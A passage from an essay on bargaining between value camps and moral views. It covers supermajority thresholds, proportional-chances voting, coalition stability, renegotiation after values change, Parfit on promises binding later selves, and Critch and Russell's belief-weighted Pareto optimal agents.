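The figure of 64% comes from geometry. Suppose the current policy is the average of everyone's favourites. A proposal to move it in some direction appeals only to people whose favourites lie on that side of a line through the average. If the favourites fill a triangle evenly, at most five ninths of people can be on one side. With more issues the maximum rises, but it never exceeds 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%.

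The parties to a value bargain are unlikely to meet the second condition. Three equal camps with different favourites form three clusters with gaps between them, and any two camps together have 66.7% of the votes, enough to pass a 64% threshold.

High thresholds also make bad terms hard to change. If A starts with 98% of the unit and every change needs unanimity, A keeps its 98%. Or suppose that payoffs are comparable between people, and that 80 voters would each gain 1 from a ban while the other 20 would each lose 10. A simple majority would pass the ban, although the losses are two and a half times the gains. A threshold of 81 votes would stop it. But if the original bargain includes a rule under which 80 voters each lose 10 and the other 20 each gain 1, the same threshold keeps that rule in place.

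So a high threshold helps prevent the bans that worry Forethought, as long as the original terms were good. A threshold above 80% would also block the takeover by 80% of humanity that Yudkowsky feared. But a high threshold gives power to whichever camp is most reluctant to agree, since that camp can demand concessions for its vote. Many constitutions reduce this problem by making some clauses harder to amend than others.

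### Giving every vote a chance

Another approach is to remove most of the incentive to form a majority. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) recommends proportional-chances voting for a moral parliament. Each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes, which is the rule Bostrom's delegates wrongly believed they were voting under.

If A and B vote to take half the unit each, and C votes to take everything, A and B each have a two-thirds chance of getting a half. On average each gets a third, the same as it would expect from voting for itself. C has a one-third chance of the whole unit, so it also expects a third. A majority no longer gains by joining forces against the minority. On average it gets its proportional share, as if it had left with its own part of the budget.

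A compromise can be better still for camps with diminishing returns. If each camp's payoff is the square root of its share, a guaranteed third is worth about 0.58, compared with 0.47 for a two-thirds chance of a half and 0.33 for a one-third chance of everything. Newberry and Ord add that even a large majority has reason to bargain with a small minority, because each vote for an option the majority hates raises that option's chance of winning.

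They illustrate this with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40% credence to a view on which only human welfare matters, 30% to one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to one that forbids pork. She would enjoy the pork pie most and the curry least. If she followed the most probable view, she would order the pork pie, and if she picked the option most likely to be permissible, she would order the linguine. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably choose the curry, because it is not strongly objectionable on any of the views.

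This depends on what the delegates have to trade. The human-welfare delegates rank the curry last, so if dinner were the only issue, they would do best to vote for the pork pie and take their 40% chance. But the rules allow vote trading, so they might switch in return for votes on another issue.

If there are only two options and nothing else to trade, there may be no compromise. Greaves considers someone who is 90% confident that eating meat is permissible and slightly better than abstaining, and 10% confident that it is seriously wrong. If the disagreement point is a lottery with a 90% chance of eating meat and a 10% chance of abstaining, any change to the odds makes one of the two views worse off, so the Nash bargaining solution is the lottery itself.

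Even when all the camps like a compromise, each may be tempted to cheat. Suppose all three have promised to vote for an equal split, and payoffs are again equal to shares. If A secretly votes to take everything while B and C keep their word, A has a one-third chance of getting the whole unit and a two-thirds chance of getting one third of it. Its expected share is five ninths, more than the third it was promised. The camps therefore need a way to hold each other to their deals, as the parties to Lloyd's contracts do.

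An honest lottery may also pick an option that hardly anyone supports. Newberry and Ord avoid this with Bostrom's trick of secretly picking the option with the most votes. Once A and B found out, they would go back to taking half each.

The hidden count doesn't prevent cycles either. Newberry and Ord describe three equally probable theories that rank three options in a rotating order, so that the parliament picks the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. They consider this a major theoretical defect, but think something like it is almost unavoidable for any method that stops improbable theories with enormous stakes from dominating every decision.

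Real camps could hold a lottery, but the losers would have to accept the result. If C won the whole unit, A and B would have two thirds of the votes and a strong reason to demand another draw. Smaller prizes would reduce this problem. If the camps held a separate draw for each thousandth of the unit, each camp's share would be within about three percentage points of a third 95% of the time. That might work for money or galaxies, but not for a decision the camps can make only once.

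### Looking past the next vote

In the cycle of three votes, A gives up 0.5 to get 0.7 and ends up with 1/3. A would have done better to turn C down, and could have worked this out in advance.

In 1974 the economist John Harsanyi argued that theories of stable agreements should assume that groups judge a move by where it finally leads. A group might accept a loss now if it expects later moves by others to lead to something better, or refuse a gain that it expects won't last. On his account, one outcome defeats another if a chain of moves leads from the second to the first, and every group that moves along the way prefers the first outcome to the situation it moves from. A set of outcomes is stable if no outcome in the set defeats another in it, and every outcome outside the set is defeated by at least one inside it.

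In three divisions of the unit, two camps get half each and the third gets nothing. Any other division leaves at least two camps with less than half, and those two can move to half each. Once A and B have half each, neither can gain by moving to another of the three divisions. But Harsanyi also let a group rearrange outsiders' payoffs, provided that the group took no more than it could get alone. C could therefore take A's half and give it to B. A would then have nothing, so it would vote with C to give the two of them half each, ending the deal between A and B.

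The economists Debraj Ray and Rajiv Vohra closed this gap in 2015 by changing the definition so that a group can't dictate what outsiders get. C then has no way to start the chain, and the deal between A and B holds. So foresight can end the cycle, but it doesn't help C. A and B abandon the equal split because they expect their new deal to last.

The game theorist Michael Chwe proposed a more cautious test in 1994, which the equal split can pass. An outcome passes if every move away from it might lead, directly or after further moves, to another passing outcome where at least one of those who moved first is no better off than before. Suppose A and B abandon the equal split and take half each. C might then offer A 0.6 and keep 0.4, leaving B with nothing. If B takes this risk seriously enough, it won't join A.

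Every division of the whole unit passes Chwe's test, even one that gives everything to A, because whatever two camps vote for themselves, the third can tempt one of them away and leave the other with nothing. Chwe meant the test to reject only outcomes that clearly would not last, so an outcome that passes may still be fragile. How long an equal split lasts depends on whether B expects A to be loyal, which the theory doesn't determine.

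B could learn from experience instead. Boehmer, Bullinger and Kerkmann (2022), in *Causes of Stability in Dynamic Coalition Formation*, study agents who move between groups and value a partner less each time that partner leaves them. In one example, Bob wants to be with Alice, who wants to be alone. He follows her forever if their preferences never change, but eventually gives up if he resents being left. Boehmer and colleagues prove that resentment stops the moves under mild conditions, including that every departure lowers the partner's value by the same amount. The agents choose companions and do not vote, so this is only weak evidence about majorities.

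### Why a junior partner might refuse

Foresight gives a bargain more protection when coalition partners could later become opponents. Suppose A has 3 votes, B has 4 and C has 5, and a majority can permanently strip a camp of its votes. Any two camps form a majority, so they can do this to the third.

If two camps strip the third of its votes, the larger of the two will have a majority and can then strip the smaller. If A and B strip C, B will have 4 of the remaining 7 votes and can strip A. If A and C strip B, C will have 5 of the remaining 8 and can strip A. If B and C strip A, C will have 5 of the remaining 9 and can strip B. A smaller partner that looks ahead will therefore refuse to join, and all three camps will keep their votes.

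Equal votes would make this bargain less secure, because A and B could strip C and neither could then outvote the other. Likewise, the members of Yudkowsky's 80% are safe only if that group wouldn't split again, with a larger part stripping a smaller one.

In 2012, the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin developed a general theory of groups whose current decisions determine who will have power later. They found that an arrangement can last because the alternatives with enough support to replace it would not last themselves. They assume that the changes people want never form a cycle, so their results don't show how three camps would divide a fixed unit by majority vote.

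### A reform that both camps want

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin also found that the same foresight can prevent improvements. In one of their examples, an elite rules through an absolute monarchy. Both the elite and the middle class would prefer a constitutional monarchy, but that would give the middle class enough power to move to full democracy, which the elite likes least. If the elite cares enough about the future, it keeps the absolute monarchy.

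Some invented numbers show how much it has to care. Each camp gets the following payoff in every period that an arrangement lasts.

| | Ruling camp | Other camp |
|---|---|---|
| Present bargain | 5 | 1 |
| After the reform | 7 | 4 |
| After the other camp uses its new power | 2 | 6 |

The reform would make both camps better off, but suppose the other camp would use its new power one period later. The ruling camp's discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next period counts compared with this one. If the ruling camp blocks the reform, its total payoff is

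5 + 5δ + 5δ² + … = 5/(1 − δ).

If it allows the reform, its total is

7 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 7 + 2δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ gives 5 for blocking the reform and 7 − 5δ for allowing it. Blocking is better for the ruling camp when 5 > 7 − 5δ, or δ > 0.4. A less patient ruling camp takes the 7 and is later left with 2. A more patient one blocks the reform, so the camps continue with 5 and 1 when they could have had 7 and 4.

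With the same numbers, a camp that looks ahead can also preserve a good bargain. Suppose a camp gets 5 under the bargain, 7 after helping a partner take away a third camp's votes, and 2 after the partner turns on it. If its discount factor is above 0.4, it refuses to help and the third camp keeps its votes. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the existing arrangement is fair.

Delaying the danger helps less than one might expect. If the other camp would wait n periods before using its new power, the ruling camp still blocks the reform when δⁿ is greater than 0.4, where δ is the discount factor per period. With a discount factor of 0.95 per year, it blocks any reform that would cost it its power within 17 years, and with a factor of 0.99, within 91 years. Parties who care about the distant future almost as much as the present, as some parties to a value bargain would, are therefore especially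 likely to block such reforms.

Uncertainty about the other camp's intentions matters more. Suppose the other camp will use its power after one period with probability q, and otherwise never will. The ruling camp then blocks the reform only if q × δ is greater than 0.4. Even an extremely patient ruling camp would accept the reform if it thought the chance of losing power was below 40%.

The other camp would promise not to use its new power, since the reform would raise its payoff from 1 to 4. But after the reform it could get 6 by breaking that promise, and the ruling camp could no longer stop it.

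## What becomes of the bargain when the parties' values change?

The camp that breaks its promise after the reform still wants what it wanted when it made the promise. A camp may also sign a bargain in good faith, keep it for fifty years, and by then no longer want what it bargained for.

Values can change in several ways. A party's goals may change as it reflects, as when camp A becomes harder to satisfy. A view may gain or lose weight because people adopt or abandon it, or because one uncertain person comes to find it more or less probable. A new view may also appear that nobody held when the parties made the bargain, so nobody bargained on its behalf.

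### A wants more, or stops caring

A got one third of the unit because its payoff was the square root of its share. Suppose that after more reflection A's payoff becomes proportional to its share, like B's. The product to maximise is then x(1 − x), which peaks at x = 1/2, so a fresh Nash bargain would give each camp half. A would gain one sixth of the unit at B's expense, so A wants to reopen the bargain and B doesn't.

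This is a redistributive renegotiation, in which one party demands a change to the bargain at another's expense. The old division is still Pareto optimal under A's new values, so any change that benefits A must leave B worse off, and A can't make it attractive to B.

Now suppose B once agreed to give up a practice that A detested. Giving it up is as bad for B as losing 0.1 units, and A paid B 0.2 units to do it. Years later, A no longer minds the practice. B would pay up to 0.1 to be free of the ban, and A would accept any payment, so both gain if B pays 0.05 to end it. This is a mutual-gain renegotiation, a change that every party prefers to keeping the bargain. A might ask for its 0.2 back, but that would be a redistributive demand, since B would rather keep the ban and the payment.

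The result of new talks depends on where they start. If the old bargain stands until both camps agree to change it, it is the disagreement point. The Nash formula then leaves A with its third of the unit, because redividing the unit creates no joint gain, and splits equally the 0.1 saved by ending the ban. A gets half the unit only if it can first cancel the bargain and both camps start again from zero. The camps therefore disagree about whether a change of values entitles a party to cancel.

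B has good reason to oppose such a right, because it would reward a camp for becoming harder to satisfy, or for pretending to. Even if A's values had never changed, A would gain by claiming that they had, since it would rather have half the unit than a third. Over the ban, A can instead pretend that it still minds and hold out for nearly the full 0.1. B can't easily check either claim.

Sometimes a party's values seem to change when it has only grown richer, and Forethought points out that the result of a Nash bargain then depends on when the parties strike it. Suppose A values its first unit at 10 and each later unit at 1, while B values every unit at 1. With ten units to divide, the Nash bargain gives A one and B nine. With a thousand units, it gives A 495.5. If the parties had fixed their shares at 10% and 90% when they had only ten units, A would get 100 of the thousand. A ranks outcomes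 the same way throughout, so it could have foreseen the problem and bargained over the thousand units from the start.

### Finding out what one wanted

By reflecting, a party can also learn more about what it already values. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, illustrate this with an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and both claim it. If they cut it in half, each gets half of what the orange could be worth to them. But the arborist wants only the seeds and the baker wants only the rind. Once they realise this, the arborist can take all the seeds and the baker all the rind, which doubles both payoffs.

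London and Mohseni prove a general version for two parties in symmetrical positions who divide something with two separable parts. If the parties might turn out to weigh the parts differently, then thinking about their values before they bargain raises the expected Nash payoff of both. The gains are largest when each party cares most about the part that the other cares least about. If the arborist and the baker had already agreed to halve the orange, the same discovery would lead them to renegotiate, and both would gain.

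The proof assumes that a party's present valuation of an option equals the average of the valuations it expects to have after reflection. This excludes a party that expects its ideals to fade, and London and Mohseni set aside cases where preferences are transformed rather than clarified. Their explanation also relies on the claim that adding feasible outcomes never lowers a party's Nash payoff, which isn't true in general. Suppose two parties each get 0 without a deal and can reach payoffs of (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75), (1, 0) or any mixture of these. The Nash solution is (0.75, 0.75). If they discover a way to reach (1, 0.7), the solution moves there, and the second party's payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.7. So a party may have reason to oppose even a search for better options, unless the old bargain guarantees it at least its current payoff.

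### When a view gains or loses weight

In Bostrom's moral parliament, every change in the person's confidence moves seats from one theory to another. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, an essay on bargaining between one person's moral views, describes a philanthropist who is 40% confident that AI safety is the priority and 60% confident that poverty is. She suspects that if she studied more philosophy, she would end up at 50% for each. The delegates for AI safety would therefore want her to study, and the delegates for poverty would want her to stop, though Plant mistakenly reverses the two sides. Lloyd, in a reply, finds the set-up slightly strange, and it is, because someone who expects good evidence to bring her to 50% should be at 50% already.

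The problem is worse in a more coherent case. Suppose a person gives camp A's view a weight of 40%, and studying is equally likely to raise this to 60% or lower it to 20%. Before she studies, the weighted Nash formula gives A a quarter of the unit, for a payoff of 0.5, and gives B three quarters. Afterwards A gets three sevenths if the weight rises and one ninth if it falls. A's average payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.494, and B's from 0.75 to 0.730. Both sides would therefore agree to freeze the weights. She would then go on acting as if A's view were 40% likely, whatever she learned.

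A commenter on the forum post *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?* suggests that a parliament whose members can make deals could choose a single goal to follow from then on, which would formally end the person's moral uncertainty. The commenter adds that this would be a good idea only if the goal could respond to facts discovered later.

Freezing the weights suits the delegates, since each is certain of its own theory and has nothing to learn, but not the person, who wanted to know which theory is true. Plant suggests adding some undecided delegates, who would have a reason to want more study. Separate camps, by contrast, have no single person behind them who wants the answer. If a camp's weight depends on how many members it has, letting the weights change also gives every camp a reason to devote resources to recruitment. The camps could instead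 give more influence to those whose predictions succeed, though this raises other problems.

### A view that had no seat

Forethought expects people to alter their own minds, some of them by becoming digital. If they do, they will probably come to hold values that none of the parties to a bargain made today anticipated.

Suppose a new camp, C, appears, and its payoff is proportional to its share. If C joins A and B as an equal, the Nash solution gives C two fifths of the unit and reduces A's share from one third to one fifth and B's from two thirds to two fifths, so neither has any reason to let C in. But if C's members broke away from B and took half of B's weight with them, A would keep its third, and B and C would get a third each. B's remaining members would then be splitting a share that B had won partly on behalf of the people who left.

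C never agreed to the bargain, so A and B can't appeal to its word, and their promises to each other give C no reason to accept its exclusion. If the camps decide by majority vote, C only has to win over A or B. A could then use C's arrival to get the larger share that B had refused to give it. A and B might avoid this by reserving some resources for views they can't yet describe, but they would have to do so before they know how many such views there will be.

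### One bargain or many

Parties could limit their exposure to these changes by making small bargains as questions come up, but this can leave one party worse off. In Jenny's case, the best compromise is to let two people die and fund the work on extinction risk, which scores 9 under both of her theories. Suppose she lets the two die today, then treats the money as a fresh question next year. Under the Nash formula she should now toss a coin, which gives an expected score of 9.5 for common-sense morality and −0.5 for the utilitarian theory. Even if Jenny's beliefs stay the same, common-sense morality gets its half of the deal and the utilitarian theory has only an even chance of getting the other half.

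Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat this as a problem of scope. Nobody can work out one bargain for a lifetime of decisions, so a usable theory must give roughly the same answers however a person divides those decisions into small groups. The Nash formula fails this test, but the averaging rule they prefer passes it as long as the decisions are separable according to every theory.

Small bargains can also go wrong because of an option that nobody wants. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine that Abdullah has to choose between grant applications but is unsure whether all animals matter morally or only humans. The scores are as follows.

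| | All animals matter | Only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose he gives both views equal weight, and the disagreement point is the worst available score under each. Without the rat experiment, that point is (10, 0) and the Nash solution is to eradicate the disease. Adding the experiment lowers the point to (−50, 0) and changes the solution to cash transfers, which the humans-only view prefers. A party that could add terrible options to the list could therefore improve its terms, much as it could by making threats. To prevent this, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest counting only Pareto optimal options when looking for the worst score.

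Plant asks how large the bargains should be, using the example of a student who must choose a career and decide where to donate. She is 40% confident that reducing existential risk is the priority and 60% confident that poverty is. If she made each choice separately, she would split her donations 40 to 60 and try to split her career the same way, probably succeeding at neither job. If she considers the choices together, she can specialise in one field and give much more of her money to the other. Plant doesn't see the difficulty of working out large bargains as an objection in principle, because planning a life is hard even for people who have no moral doubts.

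That answers the worry about complexity, but a larger bargain also leaves more time for values to change. Suppose the student's career and her donations count equally, and she wants 40% of the total to go to AI safety and 60% to international development. She can work in international development and give four fifths of her donations to AI safety. If her confidence in the two causes has reversed ten years later, AI safety should get 60% of whatever she has left to give. But even if she gives all her donations to AI safety, it gets only half of that total, so she would have to change careers.

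Plant also describes trades over time. Suppose a person is 40% confident that eating meat from factory farms is seriously wrong, and 60% confident that it is fine. The more probable view could overrule the other at dinner. It gives way in exchange for something later, perhaps more charity work, and because the weaker view could otherwise refuse to cooperate next time. This works less well if the person is steadily losing confidence in the weaker view, because that view will soon have little cooperation to withhold. And if she gives up the permissive view before the charity work is due, it is hard to say whom she would wrong by never doing it.

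### Does a promise bind a later self?

Bargains between separate people seem more secure because the person who made a promise is still there to keep it, an assumption Parfit (1973) questions in *Later selves and moral principles*. He compares a person to a nation. We may be unsure whether England was still the same nation after the Norman Conquest, but once we know which people and institutions carried on, there is nothing further to discover. Parfit thinks a person's survival likewise consists in connections such as lasting memories, intentions and character traits, and that these connections can be strong or weak. If only weak connections remain between a man and his younger self, it becomes more plausible that his younger self's promises don't bind him.

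You can promise to help me and all my later selves, just as you can promise me that you will help my children. But if you promise that your later selves will help me, you may be making a promise on someone else's behalf.

Parfit imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and makes her promise never to agree, even if he begs. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. She may feel that she made her promise to a young man who no longer exists, so the man asking can't release her from it. This differs from asking a friend never to give you cigarettes, because addiction clouds a smoker's judgement, while the middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly.

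Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that the example contradicts its own premise. If one self can't make promises for another, the young man had no right to sign away land that his later self would inherit. The wife has aged too, and if she has changed as much as her husband, neither her promise to refuse nor her marriage vows still bind her. She may then no longer be his wife, in which case the document gives her no say. Beck concludes that nobody who accepted Parfit's view could sincerely make a long-term promise.

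Parfit says only that his view of persons makes it more plausible that old promises lapse, and he denies that it proves they do. He also allows that later selves might inherit commitments, as people perhaps inherit those of their parents.

But if we apply the Russian's reasoning to camps A and B, it wrongly allows a change that only A wants and blocks one that both camps want. Once A's values have changed enough, its old promises no longer bind it, so it can demand half the unit. B, whose values haven't changed, still owes the ban to an earlier A that can no longer release it. B could avoid this by making its promise to A and all of A's later selves, but no wording would keep A bound to its own promises once its values had changed enough.

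Inheritance is the better model for camps and institutions, whose original members may all be dead. People don't usually think a treaty lapses when the government that signed it loses an election. A's successors also still hold whatever B gave up under the bargain, and it would be odd if they could keep that while refusing to give B what A promised in return.

Another approach is to give the later self a say from the start. *Choosing for changing selves* treats a person whose values will change as a group of selves who disagree, such as someone who would rather remain childless but might prefer being a parent after adopting a child. Suppose A expects to stop being easily satisfied, and its present and later selves each get half of A's weight in a single bargain meant to last. The Nash formula then gives A three sevenths of the unit and B four sevenths. Later A could still do better by bargaining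 again from zero, but it would gain only one fourteenth of the unit instead of one sixth. This approach requires A to know in advance how its values will change, as the Russian did, although he used that knowledge to limit his later self's power.

### What the other side can rely on

Yudkowsky had a different reason to keep bargains open. He didn't want the first procedure, or the AI that ran it, to settle everything for good. This concern applies to any bargain made early. If the parties will spend centuries reflecting, the values they hold when they sign will be less considered than their later ones, and a permanent bargain would enforce the earlier values anyway.

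One objection to letting a bargain lapse when a party's values change is that the other side can't rely on it. Suppose A promises B one unit a year for a century if B shuts down an industry now. If the promise is firm, B expects 100 units. If it lapses when A's values change, and there is a 5% chance of that each year, B expects about 19. Even at 1% a year, B expects only about 63. If shutting down the industry costs B 70 units, B will refuse at either level of risk. A then loses the shutdown it wants now in order to keep the freedom to leave the bargain later, which it may never use.

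Allowing renegotiation only when all parties gain would partly address both concerns. B could rely on A's payments, and the camps could still end a ban that had become pointless. But A would have to accept its third however much its values had changed, and C would get nothing. The rule would also be as hard to undo as Yudkowsky feared any compromise would be.

The parties could instead wait until they have finished reflecting, as the result about the orange might suggest. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* accepts that early deals miss out on later reflection, but points out that some deals are possible only while the parties are uncertain. Suppose two powers each have an even chance of ending up with everything once AI surpasses human abilities, and each has camp A's original payoff function. If they agree now to share equally, each is sure of 0.71,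 compared with an average of 0.5 if the winner takes all. Once one has won, it has no reason to offer the loser anything.

Lloyd proposes a rule that would cancel this kind of deal. He suggests that a person who holds several views should keep the contracts those views would have made earlier, given the facts she has now. The rule lets new information undo a contract without letting every change of heart do so, which is attractive for one person trying to act well. But if the two powers had known who would win, the winner would never have signed. Their agreement helps only if it still binds the winner after the uncertainty that made it worth signing is gone.

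## Should influence shift towards the party whose predictions come true?

The two powers are willing to share because they agree about the odds. If each were 90% sure of winning, each would expect 0.9 from letting the winner take everything and only 0.71 from sharing, so neither would sign. But differences in belief can also make a bargain possible, because each party can expect to gain from a deal that gives more to whoever turns out to be right.

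### Fixed weights when beliefs agree

Parties with the same beliefs don't need a deal that shifts influence towards the party whose predictions come true. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) recount in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* a result that Harsanyi proved in 1955 for groups in which everyone knows the probabilities. If each person and the group as a whole maximise their expected payoffs, and the group respects preferences that all its members share, then the group's payoff must be a weighted sum of the members' payoffs. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, apply this to an agent, such as a robot or a company, that makes a series of decisions for several parties. If the parties share beliefs, a Pareto optimal agent maximises a weighted sum of their payoffs with fixed weights.

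This is because an agent that can toss a coin between plans can also achieve any average of their expected payoffs, so the feasible set is convex. A straight line can touch the set at any point on its outer edge without cutting through it, and the slope of that line gives the weights. For camps A and B, weights of about 0.54 and 0.46 lead to the Nash bargain, in which A gets a third of the unit. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, so the parties still have to bargain over them.

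### A bet about a cake

In Critch and Russell's main example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. A whole cake is worth 30 to each of them, half is worth 20, and none is worth 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Each knows what the other thinks, and this hasn't changed their minds.

If the robot always shares the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. But the robot could give the whole cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green. Each then sees a 90% chance of getting 30, an expected value of 27.

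No fixed weights lead to this plan. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, sharing it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − r). These scores don't depend on the colour, so the robot gives Alice the cake if r is above two thirds, gives it to Bob if r is below one third, and has them share it in between. At exactly two thirds, the robot could let the colour break the tie between sharing and giving Alice everything, but Bob would then never get more than half.

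The bet requires weights that change. Before anyone sees the cake, a Pareto optimal plan maximises a weighted sum of what Alice expects by her beliefs and what Bob expects by his. If they start with equal weights, the part of this sum that depends on what the robot does with a red cake is

0.5 × 0.9 × (Alice's payoff) + 0.5 × 0.1 × (Bob's payoff).

So if the cake is red, the robot should act as if Alice's weight were nine times Bob's. In general, the agent multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability that party assigned to the agent's later observations. It also uses each party's own beliefs to judge which actions would benefit that party. Critch and Russell prove that every Pareto optimal plan follows this rule for some set of starting weights. If the parties share the same beliefs, each observation multiplies all their weights by the same number, so their relative weights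 stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's result.

Not every disagreement leads to a bet. If Alice and Bob were each only 60% sure of their own prediction, the weight of whoever was right would rise to 0.6. That is below two thirds, so the robot would still share the cake.

### Small disagreements over a long time

A bargain that lasts for centuries could settle thousands of these bets, and their effects multiply. Suppose that every year Alice sees a 60% chance that a certain measurement will come out high, and Bob sees a 40% chance. If it comes out high in 60 years out of 100, Alice's weight ends up about 3,300 times Bob's. This assumes that neither learns from the results, and Bob would lose much less if he adjusted his forecasts each year.

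In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) tested the rule on a small simulated grid. One party wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move had a 20% chance of slipping to the wrong square. When every move succeeded, the agent set off towards goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight moves. The second party had given those eight successes a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so the ratio of the weights had shifted about sixfold in the first party's favour.

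In a second test, the grid really was slippery, and the agent's first move failed. The first party had thought this impossible, so its weight fell to zero and could never recover. Under this rule, the same happens to any party when something it was certain would not happen does.

Desai and colleagues also ran 100 simulations from each step to estimate what the losing party still expected to get. In the first test, the second party's expectations held up until the agent turned away from goal 2, then fell sharply. The researchers warn that such a party may be tempted to stop cooperating. Their simulated parties had no way to leave, so the experiment is evidence of a motive to leave but couldn't show whether the bargain would break down. The test was also very small, as one of the conference's reviewers pointed out.

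### What Bob gains by lying

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, which presents an earlier version of the theorem, Critch (2017) warns that parties may have reasons to misreport their beliefs. The cake example supports this, although another reviewer thought the rule would remove the motive to cheat because a party gains influence by describing the world accurately.

Suppose the weights start equal and Alice reports her beliefs honestly, but Bob claims to think both colours are equally likely. If the cake is red, Alice's weight rises only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or about 0.64, so they share the cake. If it is green, Bob's weight rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83, and he gets the whole cake. By his real beliefs, Bob expects 29 instead of 27, while Alice expects only 18. If Alice tells the same lie, the weights don't change and both expect 20 again.

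### Bob asks for his half

Suppose both are honest and the cake is red. Alice has 30 and Bob has nothing. Sharing the cake now would be a redistributive renegotiation, since Bob would gain 20 and Alice would lose 10. Bob therefore has good reason to stop cooperating unless something holds him to the deal. Critch and Russell acknowledge that their kind of contract works only if the parties are willing to uphold it after the bets are settled.

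An outsider might take his side. If they think both colours are equally likely, they expect the bet to give Alice and Bob 15 each, which is less than the 20 each they could have had by sharing. More generally, if the cake is red with probability p, Alice's expected payoff is 30p and Bob's is 30(1 − p). These add up to 30, while the payoffs from sharing add up to 40, so no single estimate of p makes the bet better for both.

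The two powers' agreement differs in this respect. Anyone who accepts that their chances are even can see that, in advance, sharing benefits both powers.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that an agreement like Alice and Bob's gives an outsider no reason to support it. He imagines a poor, traditional country where everyone wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some want modern life and expect the bridge to bring it, while others want to keep their traditions and expect the bridge to change very little. An international organisation is willing to pay for the bridge if everyone agrees. Mongin thinks the organisation shouldn't treat this agreement as a reason to build.

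Mongin argues that a shared preference counts only because of the reasons behind it, and here those reasons conflict. The two groups disagree about what will happen and about what would be good, and the two disagreements cancel out. He doesn't assume that anyone in the country is irrational. *Philippe Mongin*, an obituary, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident. Mongin says such cases are common. In the standard theory of rational choice, they exist whenever two people assign different probabilities to events and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways.

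But refusing every deal between people with different beliefs would go too far. Gilboa and colleagues describe Agnes, who has an idea for a company that would make $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success but won't risk her own money. Barry thinks the chance is only 30%, but he is willing to put up the $1 million in return for half the profit. The deal doesn't depend on their disagreement, because both would still want it if they agreed on any chance of success above one in six.

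Gilboa and colleagues therefore propose a two-part test. Everyone affected must prefer the deal given their own beliefs, and there must also be a single belief under which they would all prefer it. Agnes and Barry's deal passes, but the cake bet fails. Trades based on different tastes can pass easily, since someone who prefers apples to bananas isn't making a mistake. Forethought's division of the galaxies could pass for the same reason.

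The shared belief can be one that nobody holds, because all the parties could be wrong. Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, suggest a stricter test, under which everyone must prefer the deal whichever party's beliefs are used to evaluate it. Agnes and Barry's deal also passes this test.

Both tests are harder to apply when people can't settle on exact probabilities. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, later argued that the original test may be too narrow for such people. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) finds that agreement can be spurious even among parties who consider the same range of probabilities. They can all refuse to rank one option at least as high as another, each because of a different probability in that range.

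Ceron and Vergopoulos (2017) propose a compromise that combines two scores. The first uses the parties' expected payoffs by their own beliefs, and the second uses a single social belief. Suppose the second score for the cake treats both colours as equally likely and counts Alice and Bob equally. The bet averages 27 on the first score and 15 on the second, while sharing gets 20 on both. The bet scores higher overall if the first score has more than five twelfths of the total weight. The parties would have to agree on that weight as well as on a social belief.

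### Why the parties might bet anyway

Critch in effect answers that the parties have to want the deal. If they refuse to bet, they give up gains that each believes are real. He has in mind two countries deciding whether to build a powerful AI system together. If a shared system seems less attractive than separate ones, they may race to build their own and leave less time to make them safe, even if a neutral observer doubts that the gains from betting are real.

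This is a good reason to allow bets when the parties would otherwise refuse to cooperate, and Mongin's argument doesn't rule them out. He says that spurious agreement gives an outsider no reason to support or oppose a proposal. The objection still matters for how long a deal lasts, because if Bob asks a court or a later generation to reopen the bet, they won't find any single view of the facts on which it was good for both sides. The parties also might not choose the bet in the first place. A reviewer of Desai and colleagues' paper observed that people often prefer a fair deal to a Pareto optimal one that favours somebody else.

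Before they bet, the parties should also find out why they disagree. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each secretly draw a ball from an urn of many black balls and a few white ones, then put it back. An observer asks each whether the number of white balls drawn is odd or even. Anyone who draws a white ball will assume the other person probably drew a black one, and will answer "odd". If both answer "odd", the observer can work out that both drew white balls and that the number is even. The two people would have realised this too if they had heard each other's answers.

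Critch and Russell assume that the parties have already learned what they can from each other's beliefs. Mongin cites a theorem by the game theorist Robert Aumann, which implies that ideal reasoners who start with the same beliefs can't knowingly go on disagreeing. So if Alice and Bob are ideal reasoners and still disagree after learning about each other's beliefs, they must have started with different beliefs.

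### Betting on where reflection will lead

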